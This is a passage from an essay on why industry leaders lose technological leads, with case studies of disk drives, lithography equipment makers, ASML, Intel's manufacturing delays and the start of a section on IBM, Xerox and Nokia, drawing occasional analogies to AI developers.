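A leader that delays rationally may also lose its lead without squandering it. An incumbent that never adopted the new size lost its position through its own choice, but that choice may have earned its owners more than an expensive fight to stay first. Whether it had a better choice depends on whether its aim was profit or leadership. Christensen's early work seemed to treat keeping market share as the aim, according to King and Baatartogtokh, but in 2006 Christensen wrote that he had assumed managers should maximise shareholder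 value. An AI developer that wanted to stay ahead for its own sake, or a government that wanted a national lead, would have less reason to accept a profitable decline.

### Does disruption theory predict anything?

Christensen turned the disk drive history into a general theory of disruptive innovation in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997) and, with Michael Raynor, in *The Innovator's Solution* (2003). In this theory, incumbents keep improving their products for demanding customers until the products are better than most people need. A newcomer then offers a simpler, cheaper or more convenient alternative at the bottom of the market or in a new market. The incumbents could respond, but they ignore the newcomer or retreat to their most profitable customers. The newcomer improves its product and takes the rest of the market.

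King and Baatartogtokh tested this account on 77 cases that Christensen and Raynor had used as examples. They asked experts about each case and did not mention disruption until the end of the interview, so as not to influence the answers. In EIX, an online publication on entrepreneurship, King notes that choosing the theory's own examples should have favoured the theory. The experts nevertheless thought that few of the cases fitted it completely:

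| Element of the theory | Cases out of 77 |
|---|---|
| Incumbents were steadily improving their products | 53 |
| Improvements went beyond what customers needed | 17 |
| Incumbents could have responded but failed to | 47 |
| Incumbents floundered as a result | 48 |
| All four | 7 |

A case has to pass four separate judgements to count as a full match, so even a good theory would lose some cases to experts' mistakes. Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (2015) therefore called for a more cautious reading of the result. But if the four elements were unrelated, between four and five of the 77 cases would still have all of them by coincidence. The seven full matches are not much more than that, which is weak support for a theory in which each element leads to the next.

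The experts often preferred other explanations. In at least 30% of the cases, a new opportunity had attracted so many entrants that one of them was likely to find the best business model, even if incumbents searched just as hard. In at least 40%, conditions had come to favour very large operations. Some incumbents, such as sawmill companies facing competition from plastics, couldn't realistically have responded. One researcher told King and Baatartogtokh that "on average, managers make the right choices". In that researcher's view, firms with the right capabilities tended to adopt disruptive technologies, while weaker firms made what they could from their declining markets.

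The historian Jill Lepore had already attacked the theory's evidence in *The New Yorker* in 2014. According to Slate (2014), she re-examined Christensen's examples of disk drives, mechanical excavators, department stores and steel, and found facts in each that did not fit. Seagate was supposedly a classic victim, but it was still one of the leading disk drive companies. This is a fair objection to the claim that disruption destroys incumbents, but it doesn't show that Seagate kept first place in personal computers in the early 1990s. EdSurge (2014) quoted Slate's Will Oremus, who thought Lepore had picked her counterexamples as selectively as Christensen had picked his examples.

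Another difficulty is how Christensen arrived at the theory. *How History Shaped the Innovator's Dilemma* (Nicholas, 2021) places the 1993 article in a period when scholars drew heavily on the histories of firms and industries to build theories. That is a reasonable way to find a theory, but the same history can't also serve as an independent test of it. Disk drives are also an unusual place to start, because Christensen wrote that no other industry in business history had seen such pervasive, rapid and unrelenting change.

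Christensen replied to the lack of statistical support by arguing that statistical studies used blunt measures, and that careful case histories showed his theory explained why leading firms failed in one industry after another. King and Baatartogtokh responded to that argument by studying cases, so their results are harder for Christensen to dismiss than a regression would be. Christensen's reply also doesn't address the selection bias in histories of failed leaders.

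Forecasts avoid this problem because the forecaster doesn't know the outcome, and Christensen's forecasting record is poor. In the 1990s, Christensen and Joseph Bower warned that companies were ignoring 1.8-inch disk drives just as earlier leaders had ignored earlier sizes. When Gary Marks, an executive at Conner Peripherals, disagreed, they replied that Marks was making "exactly the mistake we warn against". The 1.8-inch drive found some use in very thin laptops and portable electronics, but it never displaced the larger sizes. In 2003 Christensen and Raynor predicted that ultrasound would disrupt X-ray imaging, but X-ray imaging improved so much that ultrasound remained a specialised tool. A start-up in one of Christensen's teaching cases hoped that established camera makers would ignore its very thin camera because it was disruptive, but one of them responded with a better camera and drove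 the start-up from the market.

A flexible definition of disruption makes it easier to explain such cases afterwards. King notes in EIX that Christensen later decided the iPhone was disruptive after all, but to personal computers rather than to other phones. The definition was still unsettled when Konno (2026) proposed a new one after examining 149 documents on the theory.

King and Baatartogtokh recommend treating the theory as a warning rather than a prediction. It describes a way capable managers can fail, and managers who know of it may check their assumptions more carefully, but it gives little idea of how often they will fail. The economic account is more useful for forecasting because it depends on quantities an analyst can at least try to estimate in advance: how much existing profit the new product would displace, how likely a rival is to introduce it, and whether moving first would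 keep that rival out. Even so, Igami estimated these quantities for disk drives only after the industry had settled on the 3.5-inch drive, and an analyst in 1985 would have had to guess.

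## Small redesigns that defeated leaders in chipmaking equipment

Many disk drive makers lost their positions because they adopted the next size of drive late or never. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the leading makers of lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon, lost theirs because their next-generation machines sold badly, even though they had usually invested heavily in them. Henderson and Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, argued that these firms understood the parts of the new machines but not how the parts now had to work together.

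### Knowing the parts but not how they fit

Henderson and Clark illustrate the idea with a room fan. Its components include a blade, a motor and a control system, and its architecture is the way these work together. An architectural innovation changes the links between components but leaves each component working on the same principle as before. This gives four kinds of innovation:

| | Components keep their principles | Components use new principles |
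|---|---|---|
| **Links stay the same** | Incremental: a more powerful motor for a ceiling fan | Modular: a digital dialling device in place of an analogue one in a telephone |
| **Links change** | Architectural: a portable fan, for a firm that makes ceiling fans | Radical: central air conditioning in place of fans |

The differences are matters of degree. A maker of ceiling fans may find a portable fan harder to design than it looks, even though both have a blade, a motor and a control system. A ceiling fan's motor can sit out of view behind insulation that dampens the noise, but a portable fan's motor is in the room beside the blade, and its size affects how large the blade can be and how much air the fan moves.

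In Henderson and Clark's account, experience can make such a change harder to handle:

1. Once an industry settles on a standard design, firms stop comparing different arrangements and concentrate on improving the components.
2. Each firm organises itself around that design. A fan maker sets up a motor group and a blade group, which meet about the problems that usually arise between them. Engineers also learn what they can ignore. The designers of the controls need to know the motor's power, for example, but not what it is made of.
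3. These habits save time, and people eventually follow them without thinking about them.
4. When the links change, the same groups keep meeting about the old problems and ignoring information that now matters. Because the components are familiar, the firm thinks it understands the new product.

A radical innovation is easier to recognise than an architectural one. A fan maker moving into air conditioning, for example, would easily see that it knows nothing about refrigerants. An established firm that recognises an architectural innovation must still work out which of its habits to drop, whereas a new firm can organise itself around the new design from the start.

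Engineers may not know what their methods depend on. In the 1970s, a carmaker's engineers used their usual methods to design an engine hood in a new steel that allowed thinner, lighter panels. In tests, the hood shook with the engine's vibrations. The engineers then discovered that their methods had always worked with ordinary steel, but that nobody knew quite why.

### Five generations of machines

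To print a circuit, a chipmaker coats a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive chemical called resist and shines light at it through a patterned mask. The machine that does this, an aligner, may repeat the process 20 times for one chip, and each layer must line up precisely with the one below. Henderson and Clark collected research costs and sales for every aligner development project from 1962 to 1986, and interviewed more than a hundred people. They identified four architectural innovations, which produced five generations of machine:

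| Machine | How it prints | Best-selling firm, with its share of that type's sales to 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Contact aligner | The mask touches the wafer | Cobilt, 44% |
| Proximity aligner | A small gap separates the mask from the wafer | Canon, 67% |
| Scanning projection aligner | Mirrors project the mask's image and scan it across the wafer | Perkin-Elmer, 78% |
| First-generation stepper | A lens projects the image onto one area of the wafer at a time | GCA, 55% |
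| Second-generation stepper | A larger lens does the same, and the machine realigns itself at each area | Nikon, 70% |

Kulicke and Soffa, the industry's first leader, lost its position before any of these changes. It introduced the first successful contact aligner in 1965 and had nearly all of a very small market, but by 1974 Cobilt and Kasper Instruments had replaced it.

Kasper is the best-documented case of the theory. Contact aligners often damaged the mask or contaminated the wafer, and in 1973 Kasper became the first firm to offer one that could also print across a gap, as a proximity aligner does. The mechanism that sets the gap in a contact aligner only has to separate the mask from the wafer while the machine lines them up, but in a proximity aligner it must hold the mask at a precise height and parallel to the wafer during printing, which depends on how well it works with the rest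 of the machine. Kasper modified its existing mechanism slightly and treated the new aligner as a routine addition to its range.

When customers complained about accuracy, Kasper mostly blamed their wafer processing, which had been the main problem with contact aligners. Its engineers then examined Canon's proximity aligner and called it "merely a copy" of their own. They judged it by the standards they used for contact aligners, so they overlooked the redesigned gap mechanism that made it better. Kasper's sales declined until the company left the industry in 1981. The misjudgement was probably only one of several causes, because Kasper had also struggled with automatic alignment, high-volume manufacturing and rapid changes of top management.

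Canon came to dominate proximity aligners, but Perkin-Elmer became the largest firm in the industry soon after introducing its scanning aligner in 1974. The scanning aligner kept the mask away from the wafer by projecting the mask's image onto it, so good performance now depended on how the optics interacted with the other components. Henderson and Clark describe the earlier leaders' reaction to this machine only briefly.

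Perkin-Elmer's engineers in turn misjudged the stepper. A stepper prints one small area, moves the wafer and prints the next, so its speed depends on how much area the lens covers and how strong the light is. The engineers correctly forecast how the individual components of both machines would improve, but they did not see that better lenses and resist would together give the stepper a decisive advantage. GCA took the lead, and Perkin-Elmer had only 10% of first-generation stepper sales.

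GCA, the leader Nikon displaced, also began by calling its rival's stepper a copy. Nikon had changed how the optical system worked with the rest of the machine, but GCA organised its engineers by component, and few were responsible for how the components interacted. Even after GCA recognised the threat, it could not match Nikon's performance.

But Nikon had better components too. In a later paper, *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, Henderson (1994) credits Nikon and Canon with a series of breakthroughs in lens design that took some years to reach their Western rivals. Nikon also had a growing home market. In *Determinants of Microlithography Industry Leadership*, Chuma and Aoshima (2003) write that Japanese chipmakers' success in memory chips in the 1980s supported its growth. GCA therefore lost partly because a rival did better work and had better-placed customers.

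### Too little investment or poor results

A leader could lose to a new design because it invested too little or because its investment produced poor machines. The entrant wins in both cases, so we can't tell them apart by counting winners. *Underinvestment and Incompetence as Responses to Radical Innovation* (Henderson, 1993) therefore uses data from a detailed field study of the lithography industry to examine how much firms invested and how productive their research was.

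The test depends on two meanings of "radical". An innovation is radical in the economic sense if it makes the old product uncompetitive, which gives an entrant more reason to invest than an incumbent has. It is radical in the organisational sense if it makes much of what a firm knows obsolete. The two often go together. But according to a reader's summary of the study on AcaWiki, *Underinvestment and incompetence as responses to radical innovation*, the lithography innovations were all incremental in the economic sense, while some were radical in the organisational sense. Incumbents therefore had good reason to invest in all of them, and any that invested and still failed probably had a problem with how they did their research.

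Henderson found that incumbents invested more than entrants in incremental innovation, as economic theory predicts. But when incumbents tried to exploit radical innovations, their research was significantly less productive than the entrants' research. This supports the view that experience with the old design was a handicap, although entrants such as Canon and Nikon also had skills in optics that the incumbents lacked.

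The finding matters because a leader can lose to a new generation without being any worse at research. The economist Richard Gilbert imagines a leader that has eight rivals and spends twice as much on research as each of them. If all nine firms are equally good at research, the leader accounts for 2 of every 10 units of research effort and has a 20% chance of producing the next innovation. With those odds in every generation, it would lose four times in a row about 41% of the time (0.8⁴), so four defeats alone would be weak evidence that it was worse at research. If its research were also half as productive as its rivals', its chance would fall from 20% to about 11%.

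Henderson and Clark also chose this industry partly because it offered several examples of architectural innovation hurting established firms, so we can't use it to estimate how often such innovations defeat leaders.

### How ASML overtook Nikon and Canon

ASML began in the Netherlands in 1984 as a joint venture between the electronics company Philips and ASM International, a maker of chipmaking equipment. It opened with 47 employees, some of whom worked in wooden barracks, according to a book from the publisher LannooCampus. In 1990 it still had less than 10% of the lithography market. Chuma and Aoshima give the later shares:

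| Share of the market | 1995 | 1997 | 2000 | First half of 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | 14% | 20% | 30% | 45% |
| Nikon | 45% | 43% | 36% | 31% |
| Canon | 29% | 25% | 21% | 20% |

*Architectural innovation in science-based industry* (Taji and Enami, 2023) attributes ASML's lead to two architectural innovations. In 2000 ASML introduced a machine with two stages, the platforms that hold the wafers, so the machine could measure one wafer while printing another. In 2004 it introduced immersion lithography, which puts water between the lens and the wafer to print finer patterns. Nikon introduced both in 2005 but did not regain its market share.

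The timing of the new architectures fits only part of ASML's rise. Its market share grew by 31 percentage points between 1995 and early 2002, but 16 of those points had come by 2000, the year of the first dual-stage machine, and about 7 more came from a merger with SVGL, another lithography firm. The new architectures better explain why Nikon did not recover than why it lost ground.

Another explanation is ASML's use of suppliers. ASML made only the software, and bought lenses from the German firm Carl Zeiss and stages from Philips, while Nikon made everything except the light source. Taji and Enami argue that buying components made ASML pay attention to how they fitted together. It exchanged long specifications with suppliers, including two documents on the laser that ran to 50 to 80 pages each, and had a systems engineer who adjusted some components when another fell short. Nikon had no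 such engineer. Like GCA, ASML organised its engineers by component, so this alone can't explain GCA's failure. The difference may be that somebody at ASML was responsible for the whole machine. But Taji and Enami could not find out how Nikon's engineers shared information, and one of the two researchers works for a company that supplies lasers to both ASML and Nikon.

Chuma and Aoshima doubt that outsourcing was decisive. They compared ASML's, Nikon's and Canon's machines unit by unit and found few differences that favoured ASML. All three firms bought their light sources, and Nikon and Canon had better lenses until the mid-1990s, when new measuring methods helped close the gap. ASML's modules still had to be tuned to work together after assembly, which took 20 to 30 days, about as long as at Canon, compared with 40 to 60 at Nikon. Chuma later suggested, in *Increasing Complexity and Limits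 of Organization in the Microlithography Industry*, that even an incomplete division into modules helped ASML by making communication easier during trial and error.

Chuma and Aoshima give more weight to ASML's research partners. As circuits shrank, results depended more on how the lithography machine worked with masks, resist and the chipmaker's process. ASML could study these interactions at IMEC, a Belgian research centre where chipmakers and resist makers shared projects and tried ASML's new machines. Japanese chipmakers told Nikon and Canon almost nothing about their processes until around the end of the 1990s. Demand was also moving from memory chips to more varied logic chips, which made knowledge of each customer's process more valuable.

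Government policy helped both Nikon and ASML. Japan's government started the research programme that asked Nikon to build its first stepper, and Belgium's government founded IMEC. According to *Japan* (Gomes and Okano-Heijmans, 2023), Japanese concessions to the United States later led to the decline of Japan's chip industry, which included many of Nikon's and Canon's customers. ASML was also lucky that its owner, Philips, kept it going after ASM International pulled out in 1988 and through another slump in 1991 and 1992.

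ASML is now the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest patterns. Intel adopted them late. Works in Progress' *How ASML took over the world* attributes ASML's success to collaboration with the American government, the sale of large stakes to foreign companies and a gamble on unproven technology. These factors help explain how ASML's lead became a monopoly, but ASML had overtaken Nikon before that.

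Research partnerships and changes among customers therefore probably mattered most before 2000, and architecture mattered more afterwards. It is less clear whether Nikon squandered its lead. Nikon could not make Japanese chipmakers share their secrets, and Chuma and Aoshima say Japan had no meeting place like IMEC. But Taji and Enami list several Japanese research consortia and found no papers that Nikon co-wrote with any consortium between 1995 and 2010, so Nikon may have been able to collaborate more closely.

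### What an outsider could have seen

Asking industry experts would not have been enough, because they often shared the leaders' assumptions. In the late 1970s they forecast that lithography using light would soon reach its limit. Henderson's 1994 paper reconstructs the reasoning from two formulas:

resolution = k × wavelength / NA

depth of focus = 0.5 × wavelength / NA²

Resolution is the size of the smallest detail the machine can print, so a lower number is better. NA, the numerical aperture, is a measure of the lens's size, and k depends on the resist and other conditions. Depth of focus is the margin for error in the wafer's height. The experts assumed that k was 1, and chipmakers wanted a depth of focus three times the resolution. Dividing depth of focus by resolution gives 0.5/NA, which equals 3 when NA is about 0.167. The shortest practical wavelength seemed to be 0.24 microns (thousandths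 of a millimetre), so the resolution limit was 0.24/0.167, or about 1.4 microns. The experts expected X-rays or electron beams to take over before 1990.

All three assumptions failed. By 1994 chipmakers could work with a depth of focus about equal to the resolution, which allowed an NA of 0.5, and k had fallen to 0.8 in production. With the same wavelength, the formula gives about 0.38 microns. An NA of 0.167 was also roughly the most the mirrors in Perkin-Elmer's type of scanner could achieve, so the experts had partly mistaken a limit of the leading design for a limit of light.

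An outsider with access to GCA could have learned more from its organisation chart, where the warning sign was that few engineers were responsible for how components interacted. Looking for the same sign at a leading AI lab might help in judging whether a new design could unseat it, but would show only that the lab was vulnerable, not that a better design was coming.

The timing of a threat depends partly on where the remaining technical problems lie. Adner and Kapoor (2008), in *Value Creation in Innovation Ecosystems*, studied nine generations of lithography equipment between 1962 and 2005. Firms that led in a new technology gained more when its components were hard to develop, since followers had to solve the same problems. They gained less when complements such as masks and resist were hard to develop, because customers could not fully use the new machine until these were ready, which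 gave rivals time to catch up.

Customers' behaviour was probably the best warning. Nearly half the aligners Kasper sold from 1974 could print across a gap, but customers rarely used them that way, and an outsider could have learned this by asking them. If a rival's machine has the same components and customers get much better results from it, the advantage probably lies in how the components work together. Such evidence appears only once the rival's machine is in use, but it can come years before the leader falls. GCA had about 90% of the world stepper market when Nikon introduced its first stepper in 1980. Nikon led in Japan by 1983 and in the world by 1990. An observer who watched Japanese chipmakers switch could therefore have had several years' warning, although some of those chipmakers may have switched because they preferred a domestic supplier.

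## How Intel lost its lead in chips

In the early 2010s the American company Intel was years ahead of every other chip manufacturer. By 2021 it was two generations behind Samsung and TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips to other firms' designs. Intel still sold most of the main processors in PCs and data centres, but other firms supplied the fast-growing markets for phone and AI chips.

Michael Cusumano, who has followed Intel since the early 1990s, describes two kinds of failure at the company in *Intel's Fall from Grace* (Communications of the ACM, 2024). Intel missed new markets while its old ones were highly profitable, and it stayed committed to making its own chips after this had turned from an advantage into a liability.

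Intel's failures in reading the market and in manufacturing had different effects. A leader that misreads a market can keep its lead while that lead becomes less important. Intel, for example, still supplied more than 75% of new data-centre processors in 2024. But in manufacturing it lost a lead in capability, which is a closer parallel to an AI developer falling behind.

### The lead at its height

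Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing after a length in nanometres, such as 22 or 14, although the numbers no longer match the size of anything on the chip. A smaller number means a newer process that fits more transistors, the chip's tiny switches, into the same area.

Intel had introduced a new generation of its manufacturing process every two years since 2003. In May 2011, *Intel's Revolutionary 22 nm Transistor Technology* (Bohr and Mistry, 2011) scheduled the 22-nanometre process for later that year, 14 nanometres for 2013 and 10 nanometres for 2015. The 22-nanometre process was the first to use three-dimensional transistors, which waste less power.

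Intel's head of manufacturing, William Holt, told investors in November 2014 that the company had been three to three and a half years ahead of its rivals on each of three major transistor technologies. At one generation every two years, that is at least one and a half generations. The figures are Intel's own and rely partly on projections of when rivals would catch up. But Simon Segars, the incoming head of Arm, a British firm whose chip designs competed with Intel's, had said in 2013 that nobody would dispute Intel's record of introducing new manufacturing technology first.

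Intel could also afford to stay ahead. According to *Paul Otellini's Intel*, MacSurfer's reprint of a 2013 Atlantic profile, Intel spent $19.5 billion on research and development and $20 billion on factories in 2011 and 2012. Its 2012 profit of $11 billion exceeded the combined profits of Qualcomm, Texas Instruments, Broadcom, Nvidia and Marvell.

### Phone chips

At a planning meeting in 2005, Intel's chief executive, Paul Otellini, drew a chart showing that annual sales of computing devices rose as their price fell. He expected mainstream computing to reach a billion devices a year at about $100 each. Intel's PC processors alone could sell for $100, and he told colleagues that the company would have to make chips for $10 and sell a lot of them. By Otellini's account, the company took until about 2011 to accept this.

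In 2006 Apple asked Intel to make the chip for a phone it had not yet announced. Intel's CEO, Paul Otellini, declined because Apple would not pay more than a set price, which was below Intel's forecast cost. He later said that the forecast was wrong and that the iPhone sold 100 times as many units as anyone had expected. Apple instead used an Arm-based chip made by Samsung, according to AppleInsider's *Intel chips could have powered first iPhone, CEO Otellini says*.

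Suppose, using invented figures, that designing a phone chip costs $100 million, each chip costs $8 to make, and Apple will pay $10 per chip. If Apple buys 10 million chips, Intel loses $80 million. If Apple buys a billion, Intel makes $1.9 billion. But if Intel wrongly expects each chip to cost $11 to make, it will expect to lose money at any volume. Otellini said that higher volume could not have made up the difference, so the error about costs probably mattered at least as much as the error about demand.

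Intel's decision to stop making Arm-based phone chips may have done more damage. In the early 2000s it was already making them for the popular BlackBerry phone and paying Arm a royalty. Otellini stopped this work so that Intel could develop a phone chip based on x86, the design used in its PC processors. *The ghosts of 'Wintel'* (Colvin, 2024) quotes David Yoffie, a former Intel director, calling this "a major strategic error". Intel expected to have a competitive product within a year but still had none a decade later. It gave up on phone chips in 2016 after losing billions of dollars.

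The replacement effect may have made Intel less eager to sell cheap chips, but the main technical problem was that x86 chips used too much power. Hector Ruiz, who ran Intel's rival AMD until 2008, blamed Intel's preoccupation with beating AMD. Intel could also have entered the market by licensing x86 designs to other firms, as Arm did with its own designs, but Otellini rejected this because he thought it would shrink Intel to about a third of its size.

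It is hard to show that anyone at Intel argued for a better choice at the time. Otellini said seven years later that his gut had told him to accept Apple's offer, and Yoffie's criticism of the x86 plan also came afterwards. The 2005 chart is stronger evidence, because it shows that Intel's chief executive had identified the market before Apple made its offer.

### Graphics chips, AI chips and OpenAI

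In 2005 Otellini suggested buying Nvidia, which made graphics chips, for $20 billion. The board refused because the price was about ten times Nvidia's yearly revenue and because Intel had a poor record of absorbing the companies it bought. Yoffie told Colvin that Intel had spent $12 billion on acquisitions under the previous chief executive, Craig Barrett, and that every one had failed.

Graphics chips carry out thousands of simple calculations at once, which later made them well suited to AI. In 2006 Nvidia introduced CUDA, free programming tools that work only with its chips. Intel tried and failed to develop a successful graphics chip. In 2019 it bought Habana Labs, an Israeli maker of AI chips, for $2 billion, but Cusumano writes that this acquisition clashed with another from several years earlier. By 2019 Nvidia had a 13-year head start in building software for its chips, and by December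 2024 it was worth $3.4 trillion, more than 30 times as much as Intel.

The proposal to buy Nvidia is the clearest case of someone at Intel arguing for what now looks like the better choice. But Nvidia might not have done so well as part of Intel, whose managers could have cut CUDA or made it serve the x86 business. Intel also did not lead in graphics or AI chips, so it missed a chance to gain a lead there rather than losing one it already had.

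In 2017 and 2018 Intel could have bought 15% of OpenAI for $1 billion, and perhaps received another 15% in return for selling it hardware at cost, but it declined. The price valued OpenAI at about $6.7 billion, four or five years before it released ChatGPT. Colvin's *Intel is the latest Fortune 500 giant*, citing a Reuters report, attributes the refusal to Bob Swan, who was Intel's finance chief before he became chief executive in 2018. Colvin names nobody at Intel who argued for the deal.

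A minority stake in OpenAI would not have given Intel a better AI chip, although Colvin suggests that owning 30% of the company could have put Intel at the forefront of generative AI. The 15% stake would have been worth about $12 billion in 2024, less than the $16.6 billion Intel lost in a single quarter that year. The hardware agreement might have been more valuable than the shares, because it would have given Intel an early customer with demanding AI work and so a chance to learn what its chips lacked.

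### The 10-nanometre process

Intel's manufacturing trouble began with the 14-nanometre process, one generation before the 10-nanometre process. The 2011 schedule put it in production in 2013, but it arrived in 2014. In 2013 Intel had told investors that the new process's yield, the share of chips that work, would match the previous one's by early 2014. AnandTech's *Intel’s 14nm Technology in Detail* reported in August 2014 that yields had trailed the older process at every comparable stage. Yields looked good by November, but *Intel 2014 Investor Meeting and 14nm Status* (Jones, 2014) noted how long this had taken. An outsider could therefore have seen, before the 10-nanometre process was late, that Intel was finding new processes harder to get into production.

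In April 2017, two years after the original date, the 10-nanometre process was still not in production. EEJournal's *Intel’s Semiconductor Secrets* (2017) describes a day of presentations at which Intel announced that each generation would now take about three years. The new process was to fit 2.7 times as many transistors into the same area, using several techniques at once:

- **Self-aligned quad patterning** makes lines closer together than the lithography machine can print. Engineers print widely spaced lines, coat both sides of each and remove the originals, which leaves twice as many lines. Repeating the process leaves four times as many. Intel said that it would be the first company to do this.
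- **Contact over active gate** puts a transistor's electrical contact on top of its working area rather than beside it, which saves about 10% of the space.
- **A single dummy gate** reduces the unused structures between neighbouring blocks of transistors and saves an estimated 20%.

The target was a reasonable response to the longer interval. Transistor density had doubled every two years, so a company that introduces a new process every three years needs each one to be about 2.8 times (2^1.5) as dense as the last to keep up. But larger steps are riskier. If a process needs three new techniques, and each has an independent 80% chance of being ready on time, the chance that all three will be ready is 51%.

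The technologist and investor Henry Kressel argued in Asia Times that Intel's managers took this risk without understanding it. In his account, they wanted more transistors on each wafer to earn more revenue from it, but too few of the resulting chips worked. TSMC chose a less dense process and reached production while Intel was still struggling, which is good evidence that a safer option existed. But Kressel does not name anyone at Intel who recommended that option, and he admits that outsiders can only speculate about how the company decided.

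In 2017 Intel still claimed a three-year lead because its 14-nanometre process, introduced in 2014, was about as dense as the 10-nanometre processes its rivals would release later that year. The three years measured how long ago Intel had reached that density, and its rivals were less than a year from matching it. EEJournal also doubted the figure because Intel's early 14-nanometre chips were its own processors, which it had designed together with the manufacturing process. Programmable chips, which both Intel and TSMC made, allowed a fairer comparison. Intel was only starting to ship these on its 14-nanometre process, long after TSMC had begun making them on a 16-nanometre process for Intel's competitor Xilinx.

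### The late move to extreme ultraviolet lithography

Extreme ultraviolet light has a much shorter wavelength than the light chipmakers used before, so it can print fine lines with fewer repeated steps. According to Cusumano, Intel greatly overestimated its ability to move from 14 to 10 and then to 7 nanometres without it. TSMC worked with ASML, which makes the extreme ultraviolet machines, and adopted the technology in 2019.

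These dates make it unlikely that the late move caused the original 10-nanometre delay. Intel had scheduled that process for 2015, four years before TSMC adopted extreme ultraviolet, so its realistic alternative at first was a less ambitious design. The machines were also still risky, and Intel had always solved such problems with older equipment, so it had some reason to think it could do so again. As the delay grew, that confidence became harder to justify. The late move therefore probably did more to keep Intel behind than to cause the first delay. Cusumano names no one inside Intel who pressed for an earlier switch, but the option was open by 2019, when TSMC took it.

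In 2019, Apple decided to replace the Intel processors in its computers with its own Arm-based chips, made by TSMC. Apple said its chips performed better.

### Whether TSMC would have won anyway

Intel may have been bound to lose its manufacturing lead, because TSMC could spread its costs over many customers. If developing a new process and building the factories costs $20 billion, a manufacturer that makes two million wafers has to recover $10,000 from each, while one that makes four million has to recover only $5,000. The larger manufacturer also gets more practice at finding faults. Or-Bach noted in *Intel vs. TSMC* (2014) that a handful of very high-volume designs were driving the most advanced manufacturing. Intel's failure in phones therefore also hurt its factories by leaving much of that volume to other manufacturers.

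AMD concluded in 2008 that it could not afford to keep up, and it spun off its factories. Cusumano's figures for spending on factories and equipment show how large the burden later became:

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | $25 billion (40% of revenue) | $26 billion (48%) |
| TSMC | $35 billion (46%) | $31 billion (45%) |
| AMD | $0.45 billion (1.8%) | $0.55 billion (2.4%) |

TSMC spent more than Intel in both years and did not also have to pay for product design. Cusumano sees hubris in Intel's decision to keep its strategy when nearly every other firm had decided against it. But the strategy worked extremely well until about 2014. Intel earned $66 billion under Otellini, nearly as much as in its entire history before him, and could adjust its designs and its factories to suit each other. In 2008 its managers could reasonably have taken AMD's retreat as proof that they were winning.

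The timing suggests that TSMC's volume alone did not decide the outcome. TSMC had been making chips for other companies since 1987, and by 2013 almost all chip companies outsourced their production, yet Intel was still about three years ahead. Intel then fell at least two years behind its own 2011 schedule. If its rivals had kept to their expected pace, that delay would have erased more than half of a three-and-a-half-year lead. Some of the delay was probably unavoidable, because each generation was harder to make than the last, but TSMC's safer process suggests that much of it was avoidable.

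Intel therefore squandered part of a real, measurable lead. A more cautious 10-nanometre process would probably have kept it ahead, or at least level, for several more years. Even then, Intel would probably have needed far more outside customers to keep a three-year lead through the 2020s. The main weakness in this argument is the lack of evidence that anyone at Intel argued for the cautious process at the time. If internal documents showed that the engineers had all agreed with the ambitious plan, "squandered" would be too harsh.

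### Intel in late 2026

Intel's manufacturing has improved. It now makes processors for PCs and servers with 18A, its newest process in full production. Intel (2026) announced in its second-quarter results that an improved version, 18A-P, had entered risk production, in which a chipmaker makes small batches to prove that a process works. It had also started using ASML's newest extreme ultraviolet machines to make some of its PC processors in high volume. By October it had cut the cost of 18A by 40%, but its manufacturing business still reported a loss of $1.9 billion (Hsiao, 2026, *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss*).

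Intel's manufacturing business still has few outside customers. It had revenue of $5.8 billion in the second quarter, but most of that probably came from Intel itself, because Intel subtracted $5.5 billion from its company-wide total for sales between its own divisions. On 18 November, chief executive Lip-Bu Tan said that Intel had signed its first outside customer for 18A. *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unnamed customer will use 18A-P. The Japanese chip designer Socionext had already announced plans in August to use the same process, and Intel has not explained how the new deal differs.

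Under a separate agreement, Microsoft will use Intel's technology for connecting several chips in one package, according to *인텔, 18A-P 첫 외부 고객 확보…파운드리 재건 신호탄?* (박, 2026). Intel is also seeking customers for its next process, 14A. TechSpot's *Amazon, Apple, AMD, Google, Tesla, Microsoft, Nvidia, and Qualcomm* (2026) reports that all eight companies are evaluating it, but an evaluation does not commit them to using it.

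Intel's older business is benefiting from AI because data centres need ordinary processors as well as AI chips. Xinhua's *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct* (2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $16.5 billion. Data-centre and AI revenue rose 78% from a year earlier to $7.3 billion, while revenue from the division that includes PC processors fell 5%.

The US government wants Intel to survive partly because TSMC is in Taiwan, where a conflict with China could cut off the supply of advanced chips. In August 2025 the government took about 10% of Intel in return for releasing $8.9 billion in grants that the company had already won. *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) describes court documents in which a government lawyer warned Intel not to treat the demand as a negotiation. Intel's directors considered the terms unattractive but approved the deal two days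 later. A shareholder is suing over the deal, and a judge is due to hear the case on 10 December. According to *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (Phillips, 2026), the stake was worth about $61 billion when Intel's share price reached a record in June 2026 and about $24 billion in early November.

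## Internal rivalry and fear at IBM, Xerox and Nokia

People inside IBM, Xerox and Nokia saw what their companies needed to do, and some had already begun, whereas there is little evidence that anyone at Intel argued for the cautious manufacturing process that might have kept it ahead. IBM built a hugely successful personal computer business and then took away the independence that had made it work. Xerox's researchers built a personal computer in 1973, but the company did not sell one like it until 1981. Nokia's chief executive demanded touch-screen phones about a year before Apple launched the iPhone, but his managers kept reporting that new phones were nearly ready when they were not.

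### Two businesses with one reputation

*Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope* (Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson, 2012) argues that a large firm can fail in a new market even if it sets up a separate division that works like a start-up, because its divisions still share some assets. The firm's existing customers, sales force and trusted name should give it an advantage over start-ups, and a separate division lets it avoid habits that don't suit the new market. But the divisions still share a credit rating, for example. In the financial crisis, one small unit of the insurer AIG lost so much that no other part of the company could borrow. They also share a reputation, so customers who have a bad experience with one division may stop trusting the rest.

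Economists say that two businesses have economies of scope if one firm can run both more cheaply than two separate firms could:

cost(A and B together) < cost(A alone) + cost(B alone).

If the inequality runs the other way, there are diseconomies of scope. An asset that the divisions have to share can cause these when each needs it to be different. Suppose, with invented figures in millions of dollars a year, that an old business sells to cautious customers and a new one sells to customers who want the latest product quickly:

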